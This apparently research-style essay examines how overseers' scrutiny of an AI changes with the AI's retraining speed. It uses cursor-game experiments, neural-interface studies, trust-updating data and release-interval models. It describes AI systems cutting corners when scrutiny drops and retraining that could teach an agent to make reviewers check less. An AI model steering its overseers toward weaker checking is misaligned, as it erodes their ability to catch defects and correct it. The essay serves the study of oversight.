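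A button for expressing disinterest can reduce the horizon, even if pressing it takes effort. With rewards of 8 and 10, engagement that lasts twice as long for the tempting content, and an effort penalty of 1, the minimum horizon falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. A code reviewer might similarly flag a bad habit instead of rejecting otherwise useful work. Shirali's model gives the algorithm the users' strategies from the start, so it leaves out the training time needed to learn them.

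That delay matters in the scrutiny game. Raising scrutiny from 1/2 to 2/3 leaves the human worse off by 0.014 per unit of time until the AI reacts, and better off by 0.042 per unit of time afterwards. The human therefore recovers the initial loss in a third of the time it took to build up. The human breaks even after eight months if the AI fully reacts at its next release, six months later, but in less than seven hours if it fully reacts in five. A single five-hour update probably changes a model only slightly, so the real wait would be longer, but frequent releases should still make it easier for overseers to lead.

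People can learn to lead when they see an algorithm's reaction quickly. In *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008), participants chose how much to produce in a two-firm market over 40 rounds, with a computer running the other firm. The Nash quantity was 36 and the leader's quantity was 54. Against a computer that best-responded to their previous choice, participants averaged 49 to 52 units, depending on the setting. But only 19% of first-time players produced at least 50 units in 36 or more of the 40 rounds, compared with 32% of those who played again.

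The figures were 13% and 11% against a computer that adapted more slowly because it responded to the whole history of the participants' choices. The participants who led did so by keeping their output high. They did not update less often than the computer, since both sides chose a quantity in every round.

Even a far-sighted overseer may have little reason to lead alone. Zrnic and colleagues treat the whole population as one player, but a developer usually trains on many people's records. Suppose N overseers in the scrutiny game supply equal shares of the data, and each considers only how their own scrutiny affects the AI. This has the same effect as an observed share of 1/N. With ten overseers, scrutiny settles at 0.524, barely above the Nash level of 0.5 and well below the human-led level of 0.667.

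Collective action can solve this problem, as with the ride-hailing drivers. *Understanding Model Selection For Learning In Strategic Environments* (2024) gives such action as an example of when the learning algorithm follows. An organisation could set a review policy for all its staff, but its influence would still depend on its share of the training data. A business whose data GitHub excludes from training can't lead Copilot through its reviews, however strict.

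### Do developers choose their cadence to decide who leads?

Cursor gives a different reason for its five-hour cycle. Jackson and colleagues want the training data to come from the version of the model they are training, or one close to it. Data from an older version would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. Developers with slower cycles have practical reasons too, such as the cost of testing each release.

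Zrnic and colleagues also assume that the decision-maker can measure how quickly people adapt. They suggest that large technology companies could estimate this speed with the systems they already use to detect changes in their data. To do the same, a coding agent's developer would have to separate changes in how closely people check the agent's work from changes in the tasks and in the agent itself.

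A developer also has limited control over the pace, because training has to wait for people's reactions. Composer currently receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work on longer tasks in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often, which would give the developer fewer but clearer judgements to train on.

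## Experiments with people facing machines that adapt at different speeds

People can learn to lead by trial and error only if they see how the other side reacts to them. Chasnov and colleagues tested this by varying how quickly a machine reacted. In each of their three experiments, 20 people on an online research platform moved a cursor from side to side, trying to keep an on-screen bar as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the cursor's position, h, which ran from −1 at the left edge of the window to 1 at the right, and on a number, m, that the machine chose and the person couldn't see.

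The costs were

human: h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

machine: m²/2 + h² − hm

Chasnov and colleagues chose these functions so that each kind of equilibrium would have a clearly different position. The positions below are theirs, and the costs follow from the formulas.

| Outcome | Person's position | Machine's number | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
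| Human-led | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side correctly anticipates the other's reaction | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

The machine's best response is to copy the person (m = h), and the person's is h = m/3 − 2/15. Leading almost halves the person's cost compared with the Nash equilibrium, without raising the machine's cost.

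### Seven speeds

In the first experiment, the machine followed its partial gradient. Sixty times a second, it closed a fraction α of the gap between its own number and the person's position. Chasnov and colleagues used α values of 0, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. At 0.003, the machine takes about four seconds to close half the gap, and at 0.3 it takes about a thirtieth of a second. Each person played against every speed twice, in random order, in 40-second trials. The program sometimes swapped left and right between trials so that people couldn't memorise a good position.

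When the machine adapted at its slowest speed, people's positions did not differ significantly from the Nash position (P = 0.20). At its fastest speed, they did not differ significantly from the human-led position (P = 0.49). The published t-values imply an average position of about −0.18 at the slowest speed, where the prediction was −0.2, and about 0.19 at the fastest, where it was 0.2. As the speed increased between these extremes, the typical position moved from the Nash equilibrium towards the human-led one.

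At the two extreme speeds, the person only has to find the lowest point of a fixed curve, because the height of the bar depends only on where the cursor is. When α is 0, the machine doesn't adapt and stays at its Nash value of −0.2, and when α is 1, it copies the person at every step. The intermediate speeds test adaptation better because the bar keeps changing after the person has stopped moving.

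Suppose the pair is at the Nash equilibrium and the person moves from −0.2 to −0.1. Until the machine responds, the person's cost rises from 0.144 to 0.149. Once the machine has fully adapted, the cost is only 0.116. If α is 0.3, the machine's first step brings the cost below 0.144, so the person sees the bar shrink almost at once. If α is 0.003, the bar stays taller than before for nearly a second and then shrinks slowly. By then, someone who keeps moving the cursor may already have turned back.

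People facing a fast machine therefore see the total effect of each move, while those facing a slow one see mostly the partial effect. They only need to compare the height of the bar before and after a move, so they don't have to know how the machine works or even that it is reacting to them. One participant complained that the task was "abusable if you kept your cursor still", perhaps because staying still gives the machine time to settle.

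Chasnov and colleagues reproduced the shift with a simulated person who compares the costs of two nearby positions after the machine has had time to react to each. This supports the explanation, but the simulated person also waits longer when the machine adapts faster. The wait is about a thirtieth of a second against the slowest adapting machine and 1.7 seconds against the fastest, so some of the shift comes from the longer wait.

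### Machines that change their rules between trials

In the second experiment, the machine tried to learn how people reacted to it. During each 20-second trial, it set its number m by a fixed rule, m = Lh plus a constant, where h was the person's position. It changed the rule only between trials. It started by copying the person, with L = 1. Trials came in pairs that differed only in the constant. The machine used the change in the person's median position to estimate how far people move when its number moves. It then adopted the rule that would be best if people kept reacting that way, and repeated the process for ten pairs in total.

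When L is 1, people who minimise their cost move 0.2 units in the opposite direction for each unit the machine's number moves. The machine's best reply is to raise L to 1.17. The higher L makes people react more strongly, so the machine raises L again. The process settles when L is 1.35 and people move 0.54 units for each unit the machine's number moves. At this point, called a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, each side's expectation about the other is correct.

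The final rules did not differ significantly from this prediction, but the final positions did. The t-values imply that the positions averaged about 0.25 for people and 0.33 for the machine, which is beyond the human-led equilibrium but short of the predicted 0.276 and 0.373. The 2023 paper describes the shift as significant for the rules but not for the positions. In a later account of the same experiment, Chasnov describes both as significant.

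Learning about people made the machine worse off. At the predicted equilibrium, its cost is more than twice its starting value, while the person's cost is a quarter lower. The machine correctly estimated how people responded to its number, but this did not make it a leader, because it ignored how a new rule would change that response. People do best when m is 0.7, so a machine that follows them more than one-for-one gives them a reason to move further to the right.

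In the third experiment, the machine corrected this mistake without a model of the person. It played two 20-second trials with slightly different values of L, compared its own median cost in each, and moved L in the direction that lowered the cost. Like the leader in Loftin and colleagues' method, it only had to wait for people to react before measuring the result.

When the machine's rule is m = Lh, the person's best position is

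h = (22L − 10)/(35L² − 50L + 75).

This is 0.2 when L is 1 and 0 when L is 5/11. In the second case the machine's number is also 0, which gives the machine its lowest possible cost. A leader that commits to a rule instead of a single choice reaches a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. If the machine could commit only to a single number, its best choice would be −0.08, with a cost of 0.016.

Over ten pairs of trials, play moved most of the way to the machine's optimum. The t-values imply that people's average position fell from about 0.2 to 0.04 and that L fell from 1 to 0.53. L was still significantly above 5/11. The final positions and the machine's final cost did not differ significantly from the optimum, but the P-values for the positions were 0.06 and 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so their match with the optimum is uncertain. The published statistics also fit a sample of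 10 better than the stated 20.

This shift raises the person's predicted cost from 0.080 to 0.096, which is still well below the 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium. A person who faced only this machine would have no obvious sign of being steered, because the bar was about as short as the machine's rule allowed.

In further experiments, the machine still steered people to its optimum when Chasnov and colleagues started it with L = 0, and when they moved the optimum to other points on a small grid. They also repeated all three main experiments with cost functions of a different shape and found similar shifts.

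### Showing people the partial gradient

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the speed experiment with a slightly harder task, in which the person, the AI or both chose two numbers instead of one. Each condition had 30 people, trials lasted 25 seconds, and α was 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. For each number the person chose, the Nash value was −0.25 and the human-led value was 0.25.

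When people saw only their current cost, shown as the size of a circle, their choices again moved from near the Nash equilibrium to near the human-led equilibrium as the AI adapted faster. The median was close to the Nash values at α = 0.001, close to 0 at α = 0.01, and close to the human-led values at α = 0.1.

This roughly matches what would happen if people judged each move after one second, based on the share of the AI's reaction they had seen by then. In the version where both sides chose two numbers, people would see about 6%, 45% and nearly 100% of the reaction at these three speeds, and settle at about −0.2, 0 and 0.25. The one second is an assumption, since nobody measured how long people waited, but the calculation shows that the proposed mechanism can produce the result at the middle speed as well as those at the two extremes.

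The person's cost fell as the AI became faster, but the AI's cost was lowest at the middle speed of 0.01. The AI's optimum was at 0, halfway between the two equilibria. An AI that tried several speeds and kept the one with the lowest cost to itself would therefore have settled on the middle speed. It could have come close to its best possible outcome by changing only its speed, without a model of the person.

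Another 30 people saw a map of their costs instead of a circle. The shading of a grid of 49 dots around the cursor showed what the cost would be at nearby positions if the AI's choice stayed the same, so the map displayed the partial gradient. These people's choices were closer to the Nash equilibrium than those of people who saw the circle, but a faster AI still moved them towards the human-led equilibrium.

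Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the map when it matched what they experienced. If the AI is slow, a person who moves to a lighter dot finds the new position about as light as the map showed, so on this account the map misled people because it was accurate in the short run. If the AI is fast, the shading changes on arrival, so the person learns to ignore the map and watch the colour under the cursor.

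Part of the difference may come from the sampling rate rather than the display. The program recorded 60 samples a second with the circle and 24 with the map. In the published procedure the AI updates once per sample, so at the same α it would have taken two and a half times as long to react to people who saw the map. For someone who judges each move after a second, this alone would shift the settled position at α = 0.01 from about 0 to about −0.13. Measuring the map's own contribution would require an experiment with equal update rates.

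Review tools could have a similar effect on overseers. A tool that estimates how many defects another ten minutes of reading would catch in the current release gives reviewers accurate information about the partial gradient, but it omits the effect of their reading on the next release. A reviewer who relies on the estimate would therefore tend to check at the Nash level.

Isa and colleagues also simulated a much larger game, in which a simulated person chose 64 numbers and the AI chose 128. The person changed all 64 numbers slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, let the AI take ten steps after each change, and moved towards whichever gave the lower cost. Only the AI's speed varied between runs. The pair settled at the Nash equilibrium when the AI was slowest and at the human-led equilibrium when it was fastest.

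The larger game shows that the mechanism isn't limited to a cursor on a line. Because the number of steps is fixed, it also shows that the AI's speed is enough to cause the shift without any change in patience. It can't show that people could do the same with 64 choices. A reviewer who changed dozens of habits at once would struggle to measure the small overall difference in cost amid the ordinary variation in their work.

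### Devices that learn together with their users

The machines in these games followed simple rules that people could discover in a few seconds. Neural interfaces are more complicated. They let a user control a device with signals from the muscles or brain, which a program called a decoder translates into commands. The decoder can adapt to the user while the user learns which signals produce which movements.

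Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, had 14 people chase a target on a screen with a cursor that they controlled with their forearm muscles. The decoder, which received signals from 64 electrodes, changed every 20 seconds and stayed fixed in between, so a five-minute trial involved about 15 versions. This is a small-scale version of the deployment and retraining cycle, with each batch of data lasting 20 seconds instead of several months.

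Madduri found that the decoder's learning rate could disrupt both performance and the way users and decoders adapted to each other. The telecoms company Orange reports, in an article on the published study, that fast recalibration made performance worse and that users changed their muscle strategy less than they did with slow recalibration. They seem to have stopped learning because the decoder changed faster than they could follow.

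This result differs from the cursor games, in which people did better against faster machines, probably because the machine's speed affects the user's task differently in the two settings. In the first cursor experiment, a faster machine reaches the same response sooner, which makes it more predictable. A fast decoder may instead replace a mapping before the user has finished learning it, so the user has to learn a new one.

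Leading also matters less here because, in Madduri's model, the person and the machine share the goal of making the cursor follow the target, although each has its own penalty for effort. If the penalties are small, adaptation speed mainly affects whether the pair reaches an equilibrium.

Changing the decoder's effort penalty altered how much effort users made but left performance the same. A developer could similarly shift work between an AI and its overseers without changing the results that the organisation tracks. In *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026), Sam Burden, one of the study's senior authors, describes a benign use, a rehabilitation interface that elicits muscle activity that would be hard to teach by instruction.

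It is hard to tell how much the users themselves changed. Madduri estimated each user's strategy from the relationship between the task and the muscle signals in each 20-second batch. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, objects that a new decoder also changes the situations the user has to respond to, which can change the estimate even if the user's strategy stays the same. Waggoner proves that a user who never changes and one who keeps changing can produce identical estimates. Small random changes to the decoder could help tell the two apart, because they would vary the situation independently of the user.

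Overseers' records have the same weakness, since the model and its reviewers can both differ from one release to the next. Repeatedly giving reviewers some changes with known defects would provide a fixed point of comparison.

Slower machine adaptation may not always be better. In simulations of a similar device controlled by body movements, *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* (De Santis, 2021) found that the system reached a stable equilibrium sooner when both the user and the machine adapted than when only the user did. A fairly broad range of machine speeds worked well for a given user, so the decoder's speed seems to need only a rough match to the user's.

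Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, prove that, under their assumptions, joint adaptation of decoder and user can't outperform the best fixed decoder with a user who learns optimally. However, that decoder is hard to choose in advance. *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* describes a common reason for adapting decoders: those calibrated offline perform differently in live use, because the user reacts to what the decoder does. Users partly compensate for this mismatch themselves.

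Some brain-computer interfaces train the user and the decoder in turn over successive sessions. *A Human-Machine Joint Learning Framework to Boost Endogenous BCI Training* (2023) proposes a shared objective for such training, under which users learn to produce brain signals that are easier to distinguish while the decoder learns to distinguish them. The decoder can also be designed to anticipate the user's learning. In *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces* (2013), Merel, Fox and colleagues found in simulations that joint learning improved when the decoder's updates allowed for changes in the user.

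### From cursors to oversight

These experiments are good evidence that people can lead a machine without intending to, and that how fast the machine adapts affects whether they do. They are much weaker evidence that real overseers would lead a quickly retrained AI, because the tasks left out most of what makes oversight difficult.

Most importantly, the bar immediately showed the person's whole cost. An overseer notices the effort of checking at once, but may not learn of a missed defect for months, if ever. An overseer who can't see the harm from missed defects has only that effort to judge by, and would tend to check less and less, however quickly the AI reacted. Faster releases would help overseers to lead only if defects also came to light quickly.

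The speeds also differ greatly. In the experiment by Isa and colleagues, people already stayed near the Nash equilibrium when the AI took about 12 seconds to complete half its reaction, perhaps partly because the trial ended before the AI had fully reacted. Overseers have more time, and an organisation can keep records to compare results over several releases. But a person in the cursor task only had to remember how tall the bar was a moment ago, whereas a reviewer would have to remember the results of a habit they gave up months ago.

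Participants also did not have to decide whether to trust the machine. The bar was always accurate, so they could ignore the machine altogether, whereas overseers have to judge reliability from the outputs they happen to check. Leading a slow learner requires putting up with a taller bar for a long time in the hope of a shorter one later. Participants in the experiments by Chasnov and colleagues had little reason to do this, because they received a fixed $2 however well they did.

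The first experiment's machine is a poor model of offline training because it reacted continuously to the person. A better model would keep its number fixed during each trial, record where people moved, and choose the best number for those records before the next trial. If people always best-responded, each update would remove two-thirds of the remaining distance to the Nash equilibrium. None of the three experiments included such a machine, although it would be simple to test with the same task.

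The machine that reached its own optimum was more like a deployed AI system. It updated its rule only between trials, using recorded results. During a trial the rule was fixed, but it still reacted to the person from moment to moment, as a coding agent with fixed weights reacts to a reviewer's comments. A developer who keeps whichever version of an agent has the best long-run results does much the same thing. Over many releases, this could teach the agent to respond to reviewers in ways that lead them to check less.

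## How overseers' trust and scrutiny change in practice

In the scrutiny game, an overseer who learns adjusts a little at every moment. In *The Belief Update Gate*, however, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which people's stated trust in an AI usually did not change. The 240 participants each completed ten trials of each of three tasks: grammar correction, travel planning and answering questions about images. On every trial they saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was correct, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be correct in future. The rating stayed exactly the same in 67.3% of the 7,200 trials and changed by five points or more in fewer than a quarter.

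Biswas and colleagues compared the changes with Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical rule for revising a probability. If a starting belief p₀ is worth S earlier observations, then after c correct answers and f wrong ones the belief should be

(Sp₀ + c)/(S + c + f).

With S = 10, someone who starts at 90% should drop to 82% after one failure or rise to 91% after one success. A slope of 1 would mean that ratings moved as much as this benchmark. The slope was 0.494 across all ratings, but 0.949 among those that moved. The low overall slope therefore comes largely from ratings that did not move, rather than from everyone learning at half speed.

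Biswas and colleagues warn that people's beliefs may change even when their ratings don't, because they may round their answers or not bother to report a small shift. A fitted model in which beliefs change smoothly but people report them in coarse steps predicts almost exactly the observed share of unchanged ratings. The second slope is also only descriptive, because it excludes those ratings.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which reports the original experiment, found that people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy strongly predicted whether they delegated to it. Those beliefs carried over from one task to the next, even though the AI's accuracy differed between tasks.

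### A threshold for changing one's habits

People were more likely to change their rating the further the outcome was from their belief. The odds of a change were 3.8 times as high when the outcome completely contradicted the belief as when it matched perfectly. If scrutiny has a similar threshold, the scrutiny game no longer has a single resting point.

Suppose the overseer changes scrutiny only when it is more than 0.2 away from the best response. Once the AI has settled at a = 1 − s, the distance is |1 − 2s|, so any scrutiny between 0.4 and 0.6 is a resting point. A lax overseer who tightens up in small steps stops at 0.4, where undetected harm is 0.36, while a strict one who relaxes in small steps stops at 0.6, where undetected harm is 0.16. The range is the same whichever side adapts faster, but the final level of scrutiny now depends on the starting level. The strict overseer's reluctance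 to change works as a weak form of commitment, since their loss of 0.34 is the same as if they had taken account of half of the AI's reaction.

Large jumps in scrutiny are less helpful. If an overseer raises scrutiny from 0.3 straight to the best response of 0.7, a fast AI reduces its corner-cutting to 0.3. The overseer then jumps back, and scrutiny never settles.

### Relaxing after success, waking up after failure

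Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 students and professionals who regularly used generative AI about times they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. They checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, and when the AI had been doing well. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless", one said. Some deliberately chose not to check carefully, while others noticed only afterwards that they hadn't. One of the latter said that discovering the AI had cited an article that did not exist "snapped me out of it".

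To see how long such increased alertness lasts, Dissanayake and colleagues then had 36 people complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's first attempt was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two others, and passed the checks despite a hidden defect in the remaining two.

Participants fixed 50% of the silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure (12 of 24), but only 9% of those that came after one intervening correct task (1 of 11). The difference is large but uncertain, because the second figure comes from only six people. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty, although the difference remained after adjusting for this. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

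Participants' success rate on silent defects rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after they had seen the results of their first three tasks. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of the checks were relevant to the defect, and they interpreted the results better. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but it still suggests that people can remember where to look even if their alertness fades within a task.

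An overseer like this adapts quickly after a failure and slowly otherwise, so a single speed η describes neither state well. The brief bursts of attention may also have little effect on training. If a reviewer is alert for two tasks in every hundred, about 98% of the records in the next training set come from times when the reviewer is not alert.

Overseers also cannot be relied on to notice that they have relaxed. Participants who missed a silent defect rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. In five cases, a participant's own test exposed the defect and the participant did not recognise it.

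### Approvals and interruptions over months

Field data show slower changes. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong.

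These figures compare users with different amounts of experience, so they don't show how much any one person changed. The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study in February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, and these heavy users may have been more permissive from the start.

Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by following the same 400 reviewers for up to seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The number of reviews a person had done predicted approval much better than the date did, which suggests that better agents don't fully explain the rise. In the same repositories, approval of human-written code fell over the first half of 2025, so the reviewers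 were not becoming more lenient in general.

Scrutiny also depends on what the overseer is reviewing. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to perform a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's announcement of its new default mode. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses real sessions with coding agents, found that users push back after roughly 46% of prompts, even when the agent writes all the code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of developers reported intervening because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, the most common reason given. People thus still correct problems they can see, while approving most individual actions. A model that represents scrutiny as a single number, s, can miss a large fall in one kind of scrutiny when another kind rises.

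Overseers' attention to individual commands can fade within hours. Anthropic slipped one dangerous command into the requests it showed to each of 1,053 paid testers. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop is large enough to take seriously, even though the testers had no stake in the code and Anthropic was using the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check.

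Software makes some changes in scrutiny abrupt. Once a user writes a standing rule that permits a whole class of commands, they never see a request for one again. Across all users, these abrupt changes add up to a gradual shift. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

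### When trust falls faster than it rises

Trust may also fall quickly. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on a VentureBeat survey of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July, 75% of respondents said their organisations let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August, 56% said this. This is weak evidence about trust, because the answers mix current practice with plans, and the difference may partly reflect who responded each month.

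A steep fall in trust after a failure can be reasonable. In the Bayesian example, trust falls by eight points after a failure and rises by one after a success, because the person expected success. Real overseers may react more strongly to failure than surprise alone would explain. Biswas and colleagues found that ratings were somewhat more likely to change after a failure than after an equally surprising success. Among the sequences they could classify, the most common best fit was no change at all (36%), followed by a rule with different learning rates for good and bad news (26%). They caution that ten trials are too few to identify any one person's rule with confidence.

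Asymmetry matters because it can move the resting point, which a simple change of speed cannot. Suppose an overseer closes a fixed fraction of the gap between their belief and each outcome, and that this fraction is k times larger after a failure. If the AI is right with probability p, the overseer's belief settles on average at

p/(p + k(1 − p)).

When k is 1, this equals p. When k is 3, an overseer of an AI that is right 90% of the time comes to believe it is right 75% of the time. The two rates apply to different events, so they don't cancel as the speeds in the scrutiny game do.

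### Less checking, less evidence

Both kinds of learner need to find out when the AI has failed, and people who check less find out less often. Ahana Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, builds this into a simulation of 400 people who use an AI over 100 rounds. (This is not the Biswas who studied belief ratings.) Each simulated person solves a task alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or verifies it, depending on their belief about the AI. The outcome then changes that belief. Verifying reveals how good the answer was, while accepting it unchecked gives a weaker and overly optimistic signal.

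Verification costs 0.2 times the difficulty of the task, which ranges from 0 to 1, while a correct answer is worth 1. Leaving aside partly correct answers, verifying is better than accepting when

(chance the AI is wrong) × (chance of noticing) × (chance of then solving the task) > cost of verifying.

For a task of difficulty 0.5, the cost of verifying is 0.1. An overseer who would notice 80% of wrong answers and could then solve 75% of those tasks should verify only if they believe the AI is wrong more than one time in six. As trust rises, verification stops being worthwhile, so the overseer loses the best evidence that their trust is too high.

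In the simulation, this loop alone doesn't stop people from verifying. With a poor AI and hard tasks, they still verify 29% of the time. That falls to 0.2% when people also find unchecked use more attractive because their peers are doing it. Losing the evidence that verification provides has a smaller effect, because people who don't verify still learn something. Their average trust in a poor AI ends at 0.534, compared with 0.497 when verification reveals its faults.

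In a simulated population where peer influence had reduced the verification rate to 4%, cutting the burden of verification by three-quarters raised the rate only to 12%. Letting people see their peers verify raised it to 100%, but Biswas made this influence more than three times as strong as the harmful one, so the comparison favours it. The simulation is not fitted to data, and its AI never changes, so it can't show what happens when a developer retrains the AI on the unchecked approvals.

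The code review example shows how lost evidence and asymmetry interact. Suppose the reviewer judges each release by the defects they find and doesn't account for those they miss. As before, careful reading finds 80% of defects and skimming finds 30%, and careful reading is worthwhile when the defect rate is above 16.7%.

| Release and current habit | True defect rate | Defects found per 100 changes | Believed defect rate, k = 1 | Believed defect rate, k = 3 |
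|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release 1, careful reading | 10% | 8 | 8% | 21% |
| Release 1, skimming | 10% | 3 | 3% | 8% |
| Release 2, careful reading | 25% | 20 | 20% | 43% |
| Release 2, skimming | 25% | 7.5 | 7.5% | 20% |

A reviewer who weighs successes and failures equally (k = 1) and is skimming when release 2 arrives will keep skimming, although careful reading would now save time overall. Only evidence from outside the review, such as a customer complaint, would reveal the mistake. A reviewer who reacts three times as strongly to failures will switch to careful reading. With release 1, the same reviewer keeps whichever habit they already have. Careful reading then takes more of their time than skimming, but it keeps mistaken approvals out of the training data.

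Lost evidence also makes scrutiny slower to recover than to decline. In the scrutiny game with a fast AI, an overseer who reacts to current behaviour changes scrutiny, s, at the rate η(1 − 2s). If evidence comes only from the work they check, the rate becomes ηs(1 − 2s), and scrutiny would stay at zero if it started there. With η at 0.1 per month, this overseer takes four months to lower scrutiny from 0.99 to 0.75 but 39 months to raise it from 0.01 to 0.25. With full evidence, each change would take about three and a half months. If even a tenth of the evidence from unchecked work reached the overseer, the recovery would take 16 months instead of 39.

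Overseers may also become less able to use the evidence. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation erodes the skills needed to recognise errors. This loss of skill would be a still slower process, and an overseer who returned to careful reading would catch fewer errors than before.

### Overseers differ from one another

In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), a study of 6,819 accepted changes written by agents, found that occasional contributors to a project tend to merge an agent's code even when verification is incomplete.

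People also differ in whether they adjust. In the belief data, a no-change rule was the best fit in all three tasks for 17.5% of participants and in none of the tasks for 52%. Participants whose ratings never changed had seen outcomes as surprising as those the others saw, but by the end of a task their ratings were on average 30 points from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21 points for everyone else. Neither knowledge of AI nor a general tendency to trust automation predicted whose ratings would stay the same.

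Yu and colleagues found that 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% did not change. These shares probably exaggerate the differences between people. Half the reviewers had done 17 or fewer reviews, so chance alone could make many of them seem to change. Most of those who did not change had never approved anything.

Overseers who never adjust can shift the equilibrium for those who do. Suppose one overseer in five never checks, the others best-respond, and the AI adapts to the average. Corner-cutting then settles at 0.56 instead of 0.5, and the overseers who check must raise their scrutiny to 0.56. They work harder but let through about as much harm as before (0.25), while the overseers who never check let through 0.56.

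When a developer pools thousands of overseers' records, their behavior may appear to change smoothly even if each person's changes in jumps, because the jumps come at different times. The pooled data can still change abruptly when something affects everyone at once. On 14 August 2026, for example, Anthropic began switching new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans from manual approval to the automated check, unless users had chosen another default. A change like this can alter the next training set more than months of gradual habituation, even if no overseer has learned anything about the AI.

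## How the interval between model releases changes the outcome

The interval between releases determines how far overseers have adapted to one model by the time the developer finishes collecting data for the next. This affects whether the model and overseers reach a stable state, which state they reach, what the developer learns from each release, and how much of the overseers' knowledge is out of date.

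### Longer intervals can cause overshooting

Suppose that in the scrutiny game each release best-responds to the scrutiny that the developer last observed, so a = 1 − s. The human then closes 10% of the gap between s and the best response, s = a, on each of the N days before the next release. If scrutiny was d above the Nash level of 1/2 when the developer trained the new version, that version's corner-cutting is d below 1/2. After N days, 0.9^N of the gap between the two remains, so scrutiny's distance from 1/2 is

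d × (2 × 0.9^N − 1).

Each release multiplies the deviation by the factor in brackets.

| Days between releases | Factor per release | Time until less than 5% of the deviation remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 14 days |
| 7 | −0.04 | 7 days |
| 30 | −0.92 | 1,020 days |

A negative factor means scrutiny overshoots. Suppose scrutiny starts at 0.7 and releases are monthly. The first release cuts corners at 0.3, and within a month scrutiny has fallen to 0.32. The second release, trained for an overseer who checks little, cuts corners at 0.68. When it arrives, undetected harm is 0.47, nearly twice the Nash level of 0.25. A month later scrutiny is back up to 0.67, and the third release is cautious again.

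Weekly releases work so well here because the human closes about half of the gap in a week, and the midpoint of s and 1 − s is 1/2. The best interval would be different with other cost functions. The deviation shrinks by 19% a day with releases every five hours and by 20% a day with daily releases, so releasing more often than once a day makes almost no difference.

The size of the swings also depends on which data the developer uses. If the developer trains each monthly release on the average scrutiny over the whole month, the swings shrink by about half with each release, compared with 8% if the developer uses only the last day's scrutiny. The average includes the days when overseers were still adjusting, which moderates the model's response. Keeping only the most recent records because they seem most relevant could therefore make the swings worse.

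A penalty in training can also damp the swings. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies outcomes that depend partly on a fixed signal and partly on β times the current model's prediction. Each retraining multiplies the deviation from the resting point by

β/(1 + δ),

where δ is the strength of a penalty on large predictions. In the scrutiny game with fully adapted overseers, β is −1, so the deviation never shrinks without a penalty and always shrinks with one. Setting δ to 1 amounts to adding a²/2 to the AI's loss, the penalty that moves the resting point to the AI-led level. With monthly releases and overseers who close 10% of the gap a day, it also changes the factor from −0.92 to −0.44. A developer who adds the penalty only for stability would therefore change the overseers' long-run scrutiny too.

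Hardt also shows that a developer can calculate the resting point from three successive versions. In the monthly example, corner-cutting goes from 0.30 to 0.68 to 0.33, so the second change is −0.92 times the first. With that ratio and any two of the versions, the developer can calculate that the resting point, around which corner-cutting swings, is 0.5. This works only if nothing else changes between releases, because a drift in the tasks or in the strength of the overseers' reaction would also affect the ratio.

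### Is it worth waiting until people settle?

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) compares retraining a model in every round with waiting until people have finished reacting to it before retraining. In one of the paper's examples, each round's data are a mixture of the previous round's data and the data that people's full reaction to the current model would produce. This mixture has the same form as the human's 10% steps.

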